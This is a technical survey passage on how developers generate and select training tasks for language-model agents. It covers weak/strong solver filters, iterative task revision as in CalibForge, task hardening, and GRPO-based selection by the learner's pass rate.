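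The pipeline switched back to DeepSeek-R1 as the weak solver because the tasks selected with Qwen3-30B were judged too simple, based on how quickly DeepSeek-V3.1 solved them. But Qwen3-30B had failed all of these tasks, including those that DeepSeek-V3.1 solved in one or two rounds. For every 1,000 candidates, the switch discards at least 146 tasks that Qwen3-30B fails, DeepSeek-R1 answers from memory and DeepSeek-V3.1 completes with tools. These may be the tasks closest to the learner's frontier.

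There are good arguments for this choice too. Because the learner imitates complete solutions, matching task difficulty precisely to its own pass rate matters less than it would in reinforcement learning. An agent may also learn little from short solutions. Solutions from the wider gap average 0.85 tool calls, so at least 15% of them must contain none. In those cases DeepSeek-V3.1 answered from memory or by reasoning, and a learner that imitated it would get no practice in searching.

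But the original tasks may be too far ahead of the learner. Even after training and with tools, Qwen3-30B failed all eight attempts on about 59% of held-out tasks from the same pipeline. DeepSeek-R1 could not solve those tasks unaided. An experiment would settle this by training the same learner on equal numbers of tasks from the original and wider gaps and comparing the results.

The mismatch would be less of a problem if tasks that are hard for one model were usually hard for others. *AGORA* (2026), which describes a benchmark of workplace document tasks, offers some evidence on this. Its developers discarded every task that all three models on a panel could solve, then gave 102 of the discarded tasks to two strong models from outside the panel. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of them and GLM-5.1 solved 95%, compared with about 59% and 50% of the tasks they had kept. Tasks that were easy for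 the panel were also easy for these other strong models. This is reassuring when the weak solver and the learner are about equally capable, but it is less relevant to a filter that uses DeepSeek-R1 to choose tasks for an 8-billion-parameter model, because the tasks that DeepSeek-R1 finds easy may be the ones the smaller model needs to practise.

### A gap in tools and a gap in model strength

In the original pair of solvers, DeepSeek-V3.1 has tools and is also the stronger model. The narrower gap keeps only the difference in tools. It still yields 24.0%, compared with 33.1% for the original pair, so tools alone are enough to produce about three quarters as many tasks. The stronger model accounts for the rest, partly because it uses the tools better. Chen and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-V3.1 without tools, which would have shown how many tasks require only a stronger model.

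The two kinds of gap select different kinds of tasks. If a model fails a task alone and completes it with tools, it probably lacked a fact it could look up or a calculation it could run. The learner will have the same tools, so it mainly needs to learn when and how to use them. This kind of gap is also the closer parallel to Vygotsky's idea.

If a stronger model completes a task that a weaker one fails, and tools don't explain the difference, the stronger model has knowledge or reasoning ability that the weaker one lacks. A small learner may not be able to learn this from a few thousand examples. If the strong solver remembers a fact, its trajectory gives the answer without showing where the fact came from. A learner that imitates this trajectory may learn to assert things it has no basis for.

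When the strong solver has tools and also reasons better than the weak one, its success on a task doesn't show which advantage the task depends on. Running the strong solver once more on each task without tools would show this. A developer who wants better search agents could then favour the tasks that need tools, and one who wants a better reasoner could favour the others.

*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse et al., 2026) points out that the two solvers can also be the same model in different modes. The strong version might get more computing time, combine several of its own answers or see information the weak version lacks.

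### Other filters based on a solver gap

Kulikov and colleagues, at Meta, built an agent that writes tasks and revises them until they separate a weak solver from a strong one. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the large Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes a similar filter for mathematics and science problems and a rather different one for web-search questions. The table compares their criteria with those of Chen and colleagues.

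| Tasks | Weak side | Strong side | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, research questions | DeepSeek-R1 without tools fails | DeepSeek-V3.1 with tools succeeds at least once in three attempts | Qwen3 models, by imitation |
| Kulikov and colleagues, computer science questions | Qwen3.5-4B averages below 50% over three attempts | Qwen3.5-397B averages at least 65%, and at least 20 points more than the weak solver | Qwen3.5-4B, by reinforcement learning |
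| *GLM-5*, mathematics and science | GLM-4.7 succeeds rarely or never | Stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro can solve the problem | GLM-5, by reinforcement learning |
| *GLM-5*, web search | A model without tools fails eight times, and an early search agent can't solve the question in a few steps | No strong solver; an agent checks the answer against evidence | GLM-5, by reinforcement learning |

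Kulikov and colleagues avoid the mismatch between weak solver and learner by using the same model for both. They also set a stricter requirement for the strong solver, which must average at least 65% on a task. This excludes tasks on which it usually does badly and only occasionally does well. Each answer is scored against a list of criteria because the questions have no single right answer. For tasks with a checkable answer, they suggest requiring that the strong solver's majority answer be right and the weak solver's be wrong.

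A minimum gap between the solvers' scores is hard to achieve, even with very different models. Kulikov and colleagues had a model write computer science questions from research papers without any feedback from the solvers. The small solver averaged 67.7% on these questions, and the large one, with about a hundred times as many parameters, averaged 69.6%. Most of the questions were too general to reveal a difference between the solvers.

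Legal questions had the opposite problem. Without feedback, the small model averaged 15.9% and the large one 71.7%, a gap of almost 56 points. Most of these questions would have met the thresholds for computer science, but they were poorly suited to reinforcement learning. On many of them, the small model scored zero in at least four of its five attempts, so the training algorithm had almost no better attempts to reinforce. Kulikov and colleagues dropped the fixed thresholds and had another model judge whether each question suited the training method. On the accepted questions, the small model's average rose to 28.3% and the gap narrowed to 41.5 points.

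The best gap between the weak and strong solvers therefore depends on how the learner will train. A wide gap is less of a problem for imitation than for reinforcement learning, where the learner itself must sometimes succeed.

The mathematics filter for GLM-5 relies only on differences between models, and the strong solvers named as examples are from OpenAI and Google. A developer that uses outside models as strong solvers can select problems that none of its own models can solve. The report calls these models teachers, but in this stage they are used to show that a problem is solvable, not to provide solutions for GLM-5 to imitate. The weak solver is GLM-4.7, GLM-5's predecessor. It is closer to the learner than DeepSeek-R1 was to Qwen3-8B, although GLM-5 may already be able to solve some of the problems that GLM-4.7 could not.

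### Checking answers without a strong solver

For its web-search questions, the GLM-5 team replaced the strong solver with a separate check of the answer. A verification agent tests the answer in the key, along with candidate answers from the early search agent's attempts, against the evidence. It rejects the question if more than one answer fits, the evidence conflicts or the key is wrong. A question can pass even if no agent has solved it from scratch, so the pool can include tasks that no available solver can complete.

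Some developers filter only for difficulty. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (May 2026) describes sampling 32 answers to each web question from Qwen3-Next-80B without tools and keeping the questions with a success score below 0.3. This removes easy questions but sets no limit on difficulty, so questions with wrong answer keys pass easily. In reinforcement learning, these questions mostly waste computing time because no attempt earns a reward, but an attempt that happens to match a wrong key would reinforce a mistake.

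*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) screens tasks for difficulty without having any model attempt them. Its pipeline builds analysis tasks in fields such as finance and law. One model sees an outline of the task with the answers hidden and estimates the shortest route a professional would take to reach them. Another model ranks the tasks in each batch. The pipeline keeps the top-ranked tasks, discards the bottom-ranked ones and tries to make those in the middle harder.

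To check the answer, a second agent receives the first agent's evidence but not its conclusions, and has to derive the conclusions itself. A third agent compares the two analyses and reopens the sources, in case both agents made the same mistake. This works because much of the difficulty lies in finding the right evidence, and an agent that already has it can confirm an answer it might never have reached alone. The comparison exposed faults in 5.9% of the finance tasks and 16.2% of the law tasks, and the pipeline then repaired them.

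The finance tasks were hard even though they weren't selected because a solver had failed them. Six recent models passed between 19.4% and 66.4% of them. But the checking takes a lot of computation. The median task took 24.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while the averages published by Chen, Qiao and colleagues imply about 1.2 million for each task their solver-gap pipeline accepts. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but a twentyfold difference helps explain why developers often rely on a strong solver's success instead of checking the answer.

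## Rewriting tasks until the solvers disagree

Filtering out a task that both solvers complete wastes the work of building it. The waste is substantial for command-line tasks, because each needs its own software environment, starting files and tests. A developer can instead show the solvers' results to the model that wrote the task and have that model revise it.

Chen and colleagues used the strong solver only after they had finished rewriting a question. *CalibForge* describes a system that runs both solvers during the rewriting. The authoring model changes the task based on which solvers passed and on both solvers' full trajectories.

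### How CalibForge builds a task

The authoring agent is DeepSeek-V4-Pro with web search, a command line and a file editor. It starts from a clue, which names a domain and gives a few hints about skills and tools. In one example, the clue named data processing as the domain and gave hints about parsing binary files and recovering data. The agent ran 24 searches for real engineering problems. It rejected repairing damaged Git repositories as too close to existing tasks and repairing Parquet data files as too shallow. It settled on a corrupted log from an environmental monitoring station.

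In the finished task, a power failure has damaged a binary file of temperature, humidity, pressure and CO₂ readings. The solver gets the file and a description of its format. It has to recover the valid readings, drop records with wrong checksums or impossible values, and write the rest to a table sorted by time. Eleven tests check the table.

Every candidate task goes through two checks before a solver attempts it. First, the system builds the environment and runs the tests before anything is changed, to confirm that they all fail. A test that passed at this point would reward an agent for doing nothing. The authoring agent then solves its own task in a fresh copy of the environment and runs the tests again. If the task fails either check, the agent repairs it and repeats both.

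Each solver then works in its own copy and gets one attempt of at most 100 steps and 30 minutes. The authoring agent receives the test result, the number of steps, the solver's assessment of the task's difficulty, a diagnosis of any failure and the full trajectory. It can change the instruction, the files or the tests, or search the web again and take the task in a different direction. The revised task must pass both checks again before the solvers retry it. The system discards a candidate that still has no acceptable version after 50 rounds.

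### Two acceptance rules

Let y be 1 if a solver passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. The contrastive rule uses a strong solver s and a weak solver w:

accept if y_s = 1 and y_w = 0.

The multi-solver rule uses K different models and asks only that they disagree:

accept if 0 < y₁ + y₂ + … + y_K < K.

The contrastive rule uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the strong solver and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the same family, as the weak solver. The multi-solver rule uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Only one of four possible outcomes satisfies the contrastive rule, while six of eight satisfy the multi-solver rule.

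Under the contrastive rule, the authoring agent looks for different problems depending on the outcome.

| Strong solver | Weak solver | What the authoring agent looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The task meets the rule, so the agent can stop or keep improving it |
| Passes | Passes | A shortcut, or a task that is simply too easy |
| Fails | Fails | An impossible task, an unclear instruction or faulty tests |
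| Fails | Passes | A leaked solution, results that vary at random or misleading wording |

One of three published revisions involved a task to repair corrupted transaction records. Both solvers passed in the first round, the strong one in 8 steps. The instruction had given the exact position of every field, named the two kinds of damage and included a worked example of a repaired date. The authoring agent removed these hints, so the solver had to work out the damage from the records and a layout specification. The strong solver passed the new version and the weak one failed.

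A task about comparing two exports of a customer database had the opposite problem. All three solvers in the pool failed it in the same way. One export had an extra column, and the solvers reported a customer as modified because of it, while the tests counted only changes to fields that both exports shared. The instruction hadn't specified which reading was right. Once the authoring agent added the tests' rule to the instruction, two of the three solvers passed.

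In the third case, the weak solver passed and the strong one failed. The task was to fix the encryption in a password manager. DeepSeek-V4-Pro encrypted all the sensitive fields together, which was a valid solution, but the tests required each field to be encrypted separately. DeepSeek-V4-Flash happened to encrypt them separately. The authoring agent rewrote the tests to check the security properties under any layout, after which the strong solver passed and the weak one failed.

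The password task also exposes a weakness in the multi-solver rule. With these two models in its pool, the rule would have accepted the task despite its faulty tests, because one model passed and the other failed. Tests that reject some valid solutions can easily make solvers disagree. The rule depends less on any one model's quirks, but it has no way to flag a result as suspicious when a stronger model fails and a weaker one passes.

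### From 19% to 96%

On the first probe, when both solvers first attempted the candidates, 19% met the contrastive rule. 54% had met it within five probes and 93% within twenty, and the system finally kept 96%. Both solvers passed most of the candidates that did not meet the rule on the first probe. This is unsurprising, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already solved each task as its author before attempting it again as the strong solver.

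Kulikov and colleagues saw a similar pattern with computer science questions. In each round, their system writes a new question from the same paper, using feedback on the earlier ones. Of 880 rounds that didn't produce an acceptable question, 80% failed because the question was too easy for the weak solver and 13% because the strong solver couldn't reliably answer it. An accepted question took 6.59 rounds on average. Over the rounds, the questions moved from high-level summaries to particular steps of an algorithm or numerical claims. The legal questions, by contrast, had started out too hard, and their average length fell from 1,569 to 900 characters.

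Revision may not reduce the number of solver attempts. A filter that keeps 19% of its candidates has to build and test about 5.3 for each task it keeps, while the published percentages imply that a CalibForge candidate needs between 5 and 13 probes on average before it first meets the rule. The saving has to come from revising a task instead of researching and building a new one. Revising probably takes less work when most of the environment can stay as it is.

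Revision also affects which tasks end up in the collection. Filtering favours subjects where the first draft happens to be difficult enough, and it makes no use of the information in a failed attempt. A revising author can fix an unclear instruction or faulty test and keep a sound idea that a filter would have thrown out. With a limit of five rounds, 46% of the candidates would never have met the rule, and the collection would consist of tasks that needed few changes.

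### The CalibForge collection

The final collection has 5,431 tasks, of which 4,168 come from the contrastive rule and 1,263 from the multi-solver rule. The multi-solver set originally had 1,300 tasks, but an audit found that the system had kept 37 that didn't meet the rule.

The tasks cover 16 domains. Software engineering is the largest, with 25.5% of the tasks, followed by areas such as system administration, scientific computing and security. A typical task has two starting files and seven tests. *CalibForge* labels each task with the tools and techniques it involves. About half of the 3,885 different labels appear on only one task, so the collection covers many kinds of problem. Models trained on calibrated tasks did better than models trained on tasks that the same system built without solver feedback.

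### Hardening until a solver does badly

CalibForge sets both an upper and a lower limit on difficulty, since one solver must pass and another must fail. Other systems only make tasks harder. In *Skill2Env*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from publicly shared "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes scripts for a certain kind of work, such as processing documents. They downloaded more than 47,000 skills and kept about 3,000 that were useful and could run in their environment.

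An agent turns each skill into a task, drawing on a list of 100 ways to make tasks difficult, such as splitting the necessary facts across several files or placing the right file among near-identical ones. Most have a setting the agent can adjust, such as the number of files. The agent first writes a plan that separates what the instruction will reveal, what the solver must find in the files and what the solver must infer.

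Qwen3.6-35B-A3B then attempts the task and receives a score from 0 to 1 based on a weighted list of criteria. If the score is above 0.7, another agent studies the attempt, identifies which difficulties the solver handled well, and strengthens them or adds new ones. The same Qwen model later trains on the tasks, so their difficulty is calibrated to the model as it was before training.

Hardening also worked on a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Xu and colleagues tested on 500 tasks that had gone through two rounds. The share of tasks on which the model earned full marks fell from 48.4% to 24.8% after the first round and 15.4% after the second, and its attempts grew from about 26 turns to 39.

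However, the threshold works in only one direction, so a task on which the solver scores zero stays in the collection unchanged. To guard against impossible tasks, the plan must make all the necessary evidence available to the solver, and a validation agent compares each attempt with the plan to catch inconsistent conditions and scoring errors. But no solver has to complete the final version. Impossible tasks do little harm in imitation learning, because Xu and colleagues train only on solutions that score above 0.9, and an impossible task won't produce any.

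Web-search questions are harder to protect in this way because tests don't reveal a wrong answer key. In *Synthesizing Agentic Data for Web Agents with Progressive Difficulty Enhancement Mechanisms*, Pandit, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) make each question more complex until a leading web agent fails it. The same agent checks the facts, looks for other valid answers and filters the questions. If it misreads a source in the same way when attempting the question and checking the answer, the question will look hard and its answer key will look right.

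The choice of solver also determines what a failure means. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) describes a benchmark of Korean web questions in which an agent drafts, tests and revises each synthetic question over four iterations. It keeps a question only if GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash both fail it. These models can search but can't open pages, so some of the questions may be easy for an agent with an ordinary browser.

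### Extending the solution first

A developer can also make tasks harder without using solver results to set the target difficulty. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts with 639 command-line tasks that already have working solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro adds steps to a task's solution, adapts the environment and tests, and then revises the instruction. The accepted tasks become the starting points for the next round. Fifteen rounds produced 37,484 tasks at about $0.05 each.

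One of these tasks started as a request to run a comparison tool on two pairs of files, and its solution was 10 lines long. After one round, the solver had to read the list of comparisons from a configuration file. By the fifth round, that file could contain errors that the solver had to diagnose and fix. By the fifteenth, the solver had to repair both the configuration and the data, regenerate every comparison, write two reports and pass the project's own tests. The solution had grown to 347 lines.

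Across the collection, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass@4 fell from 90% on first-round tasks to 20% by the sixth round and 2.5% by the fifteenth. The same model could write tasks it almost never solved because it never had to produce a whole solution at once. In the last round, the median rewrite added only 22 lines to a working solution, while a solver has to work out every step from the instruction and the files.

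Li and colleagues accept a task only if the reference solution passes the tests in a fresh environment and the tests check only what the solver can read in the instruction or infer from the files. The first condition proves that a working sequence of commands exists, but not that a solver could discover it from the information it is given. The second condition is therefore just as important, and it is much harder to check by machine.

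Starting from the solution produces more consistent tasks. In a small three-round experiment, 74.1% of candidates passed validation when the model extended the solution first, compared with 55.0% when it wrote the instruction first. *BenchEvolver* (2026) uses a similar order for coding problems because a model that writes a problem statement and then verifies the task can miss ambiguities and hidden assumptions. The model must also explain why the old solution fails on the new problem, which makes it harder to pass off a longer statement as a harder task. Unlike Li and colleagues' method, *BenchEvolver* also requires a target model to fail the new problem.

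Li and colleagues' method doesn't use a solver to set a target difficulty, so the tasks can become too hard for the model being trained. From the seventh round on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved at most 15% of the tasks in four attempts. A developer who wants tasks at a particular model's frontier would have to test that model on each round's tasks and choose the rounds of suitable difficulty.

### Building tasks from the learner's mistakes

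Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, make the learner itself set the target and update that target during reinforcement learning. Their agents handle customer service for a bank, a shop and an airline, following written policies. The learner attempts each task in groups of eight, and the results decide what kind of new task the system builds:

- If all eight attempts succeed, the learner has mastered the task, and the system builds a harder variant.
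- If two full groups pass without a single success, the system finds the step where the learner goes wrong and builds an easier variant around that step.
- Otherwise, it sorts the failed attempts by the kind of mistake and builds new tasks that invite the same mistakes.

It also explores policy rules that none of the training tasks cover yet.

A harder variant keeps the same rule but makes the mistake more tempting. In one banking task, the learner had to work out a customer's savings rate from several bonuses. Once the learner could do this, the system wrote a version in which the customer's balance falls below the $10,000 threshold for half the month, and the customer insists on the full rate. An easier variant keeps only the step the learner gets wrong. If the learner masters it, the system writes harder variants that move back toward the original task.

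The system builds more tasks of the kinds that have recently been useful. A task counts as a hit if the learner solves it in some attempts of a group but not all, and as a miss if it solves all of them or goes two groups without such a mixed result. For a kind of task with h recent hits and m misses, the estimated hit rate is

r = (h + 2) / (h + m + 4).

The system assigns 90% of its new tasks in proportion to these rates and spreads the other 10% evenly across all kinds of task. A kind with 8 hits and 2 misses has a rate of 0.71, so it gets about two and a half times as much of the 90% as a kind with 2 hits and 8 misses.

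Kimi-K3, the model that builds the tasks, derives the correct actions from the bank's or company's rules and runs them in the environment to check that they work. The customer and the records must supply every detail the learner needs. Kimi-K3 then reviews the task separately against the full policy. In one banking run, 97 of 114 attempts to build a task passed.

The system worked better when Kimi-K3 read the failed attempts. When it received only a general request for an easier, harder or similar task, about half of the groups on the new tasks had mixed results, compared with 57% to 69% in the full system. The learner's final score in banking was also lower, at 55.8% compared with 60.8% for the full system, and was no better than after training on the original tasks alone.

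The table compares how these systems aim for difficulty and guard against impossible tasks.

| System | Solver that sets the target | Protection against impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *CalibForge*, contrastive rule | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro completes the final version |
| Xu and colleagues | The learner before training | The plan keeps the evidence within reach, and an agent reviews each attempt |
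| Pandit and colleagues | A leading web agent | The same agent checks the facts and looks for other answers |
| Li and colleagues | None | The reference solution passes the tests, which may not check hidden requirements |
| Wang and colleagues | The learner during training | The correct actions run successfully, and tasks the learner never solves get easier variants |

### Tasks that are hard for the wrong reasons

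Of these five systems, only CalibForge requires a solver to complete the final version of a task without having seen a solution. The others depend more on the author's care and on automatic checks. But they also put the author under pressure to make tasks harder, and the easiest way to make a solver fail is often to leave something out of the instruction.

In CalibForge's transaction task, the authoring agent made the task harder by removing information from the instruction. This was fair because the solver could recover the information from the files. If the files hadn't contained it, the revision would have been unfair, but the instruction would have been just as short and the weak solver would still have failed. The strong solver's success is supposed to rule this out. But in CalibForge the strong solver and the author are the same model, so the solver may interpret a vague instruction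 the way the author meant it because they share the same tendencies. A strong solver from another developer would be a better test of the wording.

The tasks of Li and colleagues raise a similar concern. Between the first and fifteenth rounds, the median number of checks in the tests rose from 17 to 57, while the median instruction grew only from 85 to 122 words. Instruction length per check therefore fell from about five words to about two. Li and colleagues see the short instructions as evidence that the added difficulty lies in the work and not in the wording. They may be right, since the files can hold much of the information, but short instructions also leave more for the solver to infer. In their own audit, the measure of protection against hidden checks improved from 38.2% to 63.5%, which still leaves considerable room for unstated requirements.

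Even careful task authors often misjudge difficulty. *GRADS* (2026) warns that the intended difficulty of a machine-written question can differ from its difficulty for solvers, and the results of Wang and colleagues support this. Of 22 banking variants meant to be harder that the learner tried, it solved 7 in all eight of its first attempts, and of 14 meant to be easier, it failed 6 in all eight. Feedback from solvers corrects such errors, but CalibForge gives each solver only one attempt per round, so over many rounds some tasks will meet the rule by luck.

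*FinEvo* (2026) describes a system for building financial-modelling tasks in which reviewers examine each solver failure before treating it as a sign of difficulty. Of 130 failures on tasks that had already passed the automatic checks, 20 led to a revision. The reason given for 19 of those revisions, about 15% of the failures, was a problem with the task. Without the review, a task author would have counted these faults as difficulty and might have built harder versions of the faulty tasks.

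A final review can remove even more. Kulikov and colleagues ran a quality check inside their revision loop and again after it. The loop produced about 2,800 accepted computer science questions, and the final check kept only 1,300. The rejected questions relied on details of the source paper, gave too little context or had malformed scoring criteria, though all of them had already shown the required gap between the weak and strong solvers.

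## Using the learner's own pass rate during training

A difficulty label from two fixed solvers doesn't change as the learner improves. In reinforcement learning, developers don't need such labels, because the learner attempts every task several times anyway and each training step gives a new estimate of its pass rate. Wang and colleagues used these results to decide which customer-service tasks to write next. More often, developers use them to choose among tasks they already have.

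### How GRPO compares attempts

The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well the model should do. GRPO uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same question instead. If the n attempts have scores r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores).

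Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative one less probable.

Suppose the verifier gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and s of the n attempts succeed. The mean is s/n and the standard deviation is σ = √(s(n − s)) / n, so

advantage of a success = √((n − s) / s)

advantage of a failure = −√(s / (n − s)).

If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If only 1 of 8 succeeds, that success has an advantage of 2.65. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

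Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the size of the whole group's update. Let g₊ be the average change to the model's parameters that would make the successful attempts more likely, and g₋ the same for the failed ones. The update is then

σ × (g₊ − g₋).

With 8 attempts, σ is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for a single success and zero for a uniform group.

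*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises dividing by the standard deviation because it gives questions different weights according to their difficulty. Without the division, the multiplier becomes σ², which favours evenly split groups even more. Faro and colleagues divide by the mean absolute deviation, which makes the multiplier the same for every mixed group. Compared with an evenly split group, a group with one success in eight therefore has 44% of the weight with no division, 66% with the standard deviation and 100% with the mean absolute deviation. This choice affects how much the learner trains on hard tasks even if the developer doesn't select tasks by difficulty.

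### The chance of a mixed group

If the learner's pass rate on a task is p, the chance that a group of n attempts contains both successes and failures is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 16 attempts and a pass rate of 50%, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures is 99.997%. With a pass rate of 1%, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, so the learner makes about 108 attempts for each group it can learn from. A task with a pass rate of 99% requires just as many.

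Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. With groups of 8 attempts, a common size, 44% of groups would be uniform. Larger groups help most on hard problems. A problem with a 50% pass rate needs 11 attempts to get 95% of the average update that a very large group would give, while one with a 5% pass rate needs 69.

### Why one half might be the best pass rate

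Many selection methods score a task by p(1 − p), where p is the learner's pass rate on that task. This is the variance of a result scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The score peaks at 0.25 when the pass rate is 50%, and falls to 0.09 at 10% and about 0.01 at 1%.

*LILO* (Foster, Sims et al., 2025) calls this score learnability. It shows for several training algorithms, under simplifying assumptions, that the expected improvement from one update is at most an amount proportional to p(1 − p). A low score therefore means the model can't learn much from the task in one update, but a high score doesn't guarantee that it will. The paper gives the example of asking how a coin has just landed, where the model is right half the time and the score is as high as possible, but there is nothing to learn.

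Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, offer another argument. They compare the starting model with the best model that training could reach, given a penalty of strength β for moving away from the start. They state that the distance between the two is at least p(1 − p) / 2β². The exact distance, by their own formula, is

log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β.

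At β = 1 and p = 0.9, this comes to 0.035, below the supposed minimum of 0.045, so the bound is only an approximation for strong penalties. With a weak penalty, the distance peaks on much harder tasks. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the peak is at a pass rate of about 4%. The distance also measures how far the model could move in total, and a task with a large distance may still give slow progress. The case for aiming at a pass rate of one half therefore depends mainly on experiments.

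### Choosing tasks at each step

The mildest form of selection drops only questions with a pass rate of 0 or 1. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, call this dynamic sampling. The learner attempts each question 16 times, and the program keeps drawing new questions until enough remain to fill the batch. This keeps the number of useful questions per batch constant as the learner improves.

Dynamic sampling raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. It was the last of five changes that Yu and colleagues made to GRPO, so the gain may partly depend on the other four.

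Bae and colleagues tried narrower bands. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each, and averaged its scores on five tests.

| Current pass rate of the problems kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| Any | 26.3% |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% |

The steady rise suggests that a moderately narrow band helps, and a 7-billion-parameter model also improved, from 39.6% to 41.8%, with the 0.3 to 0.7 band. But the differences are small, and a single AIME answer changes the AIME score by 3.3 points and the average by about 0.7 points. Removing only the problems that the learner always solved lowered the average to 24.2%, which also points to noise because such problems contribute nothing to GRPO's updates.

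In the same experiments, Bae and colleagues applied the 0.2 to 0.8 band once, before training. This scored 26.3% with pass rates from the starting model and 28.4% with pass rates from the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 29.8% when they measured the learner's pass rates throughout training. The larger model's pass rates may have worked better than the starting model's because they selected harder problems, which suited the learner as it improved. The problems selected during training were hardest for the starting model, easier for the larger model, and easiest for the fully trained model.

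Foster and colleagues rank questions instead of setting a band. At each step they draw four times as many questions as they need, have the learner attempt each 8 times, and train on the quarter with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. They tested this on two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, with three algorithms and three mathematics datasets. Test accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.7 points, and the learner reached the best score of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps.

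The gains were smaller on the test questions than on the training questions. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, training accuracy approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, and selection didn't reduce the ratio of training to test accuracy. A model that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning hardly improved, even though Foster and colleagues still found many questions with high scores for it.

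Some researchers object that dynamic sampling neglects hard tasks. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, the model is likely to fail every attempt at a hard question, so the question is dropped and training shifts towards medium difficulty. It therefore gives hard questions more attempts. At a pass rate of 1%, going from 16 attempts to 64 raises the chance of a group with both successes and failures from 15% to 47%.

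*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) makes a subtler objection. A correct attempt at a hard question nearly always belongs to a group with both correct and incorrect attempts, so filtering leaves its average advantage about the same. Most incorrect attempts belong to all-wrong groups, where their advantage is zero, so removing those groups makes the average penalty for an incorrect attempt much larger. The paper argues that the model then learns to avoid particular mistakes more than to repeat its rare successes. But the positive and negative advantages within each remaining group still add up to zero, so the total push in each direction is as balanced as it was before filtering.

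### Estimating pass rates from old attempts

All these methods spend new attempts on tasks they then discard. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, estimate difficulty from attempts that the learner made earlier in training. A plain average of old results would describe older versions of the learner, so they give each old attempt a weight:

w = (probability that the current model would write this attempt) / (probability that the older model would).

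The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failed attempts divided by the total weight of all attempts. Suppose the learner once succeeded twice and failed twice at a task. If it is now twice as likely to write each successful attempt and half as likely to write each failed one, the estimate falls from 50% to 20%. The estimator needs no training of its own. The program limits extreme weights and estimates the difficulty of untried tasks from their similarity to 256 reference tasks.

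Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with six ways of estimating difficulty, always choosing tasks with an estimated failure rate of one half. Most of the methods sped up training, but final accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose only from 67.4% with random selection to between 67.9% and 69.8%. Asking the model to judge difficulty gave some of the less accurate estimates, but it tied with the new estimator for the highest final accuracy, 69.8%.

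The complete DARE system, which also gives the learner more attempts and hints on hard tasks and rewards shorter answers on easy ones, reached 72.6%. Zhou and colleagues say that their sampling rule keeps easy and hard tasks in the mix, but the published settings make this doubtful. The chance of drawing a task is proportional to (d(1 − d))⁵⁰, where d is its estimated failure rate. A task with d = 0.3 is about 6,000 times less likely to be drawn than one with d = 0.5, and a task with d = 0.8, where the extra attempts and hints begin, is billions of times less likely.

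### Frontier Learning: making new tasks at each step

Selection can only find useful tasks that are already in the pool. Faro and colleagues' method, Frontier Learning, makes new tasks throughout training with procedural generators, which are programs that build puzzles from rules and check the answers. No model has to write the puzzles or solve them first.

One of the puzzles is Countdown, in which the solver uses arithmetic to combine given numbers and reach a target. The generator's settings include how many numbers it gives, how large they can be and the range of the target. Faro and colleagues call each combination of settings a level. One level might give four numbers up to 10 with targets up to 100, and another might give six numbers up to 100 with targets up to 1,000. A level can supply practically unlimited puzzles.

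Nobody has to rank the levels by difficulty beforehand, which would often be hard to do. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto goals, a small grid with many boxes can be harder than a large grid with few. The method instead measures difficulty by the learner's regret on each problem. If s of n attempts succeed,

regret = 1[s ≥ 1] − s/n,

where 1[s ≥ 1] is 1 if at least one attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Regret is zero when the learner always fails or always succeeds. In between, it is the share of attempts that failed at a problem the learner has shown it can solve. The regret of a level is the average over recent problems from that level.

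Training starts with 8 levels spread across the range of settings, in a buffer with room for 100. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The program draws four levels from the buffer, favouring those with high priority. A level's priority is its regret plus 0.05 for every step since its last use.
2. It replaces each drawn level, with a probability of 30%, by a random one from the whole range. This is exploration.
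3. It may change one setting of each level it has not replaced. This is mutation, and its probability is 40% if the learner's recent success rate on the level is between 5% and 95%, 25% if the rate is higher, and 2% if it is lower.
4. It generates 16 problems from each of the four levels. The learner attempts each problem 8 times and trains on the results with GRPO.
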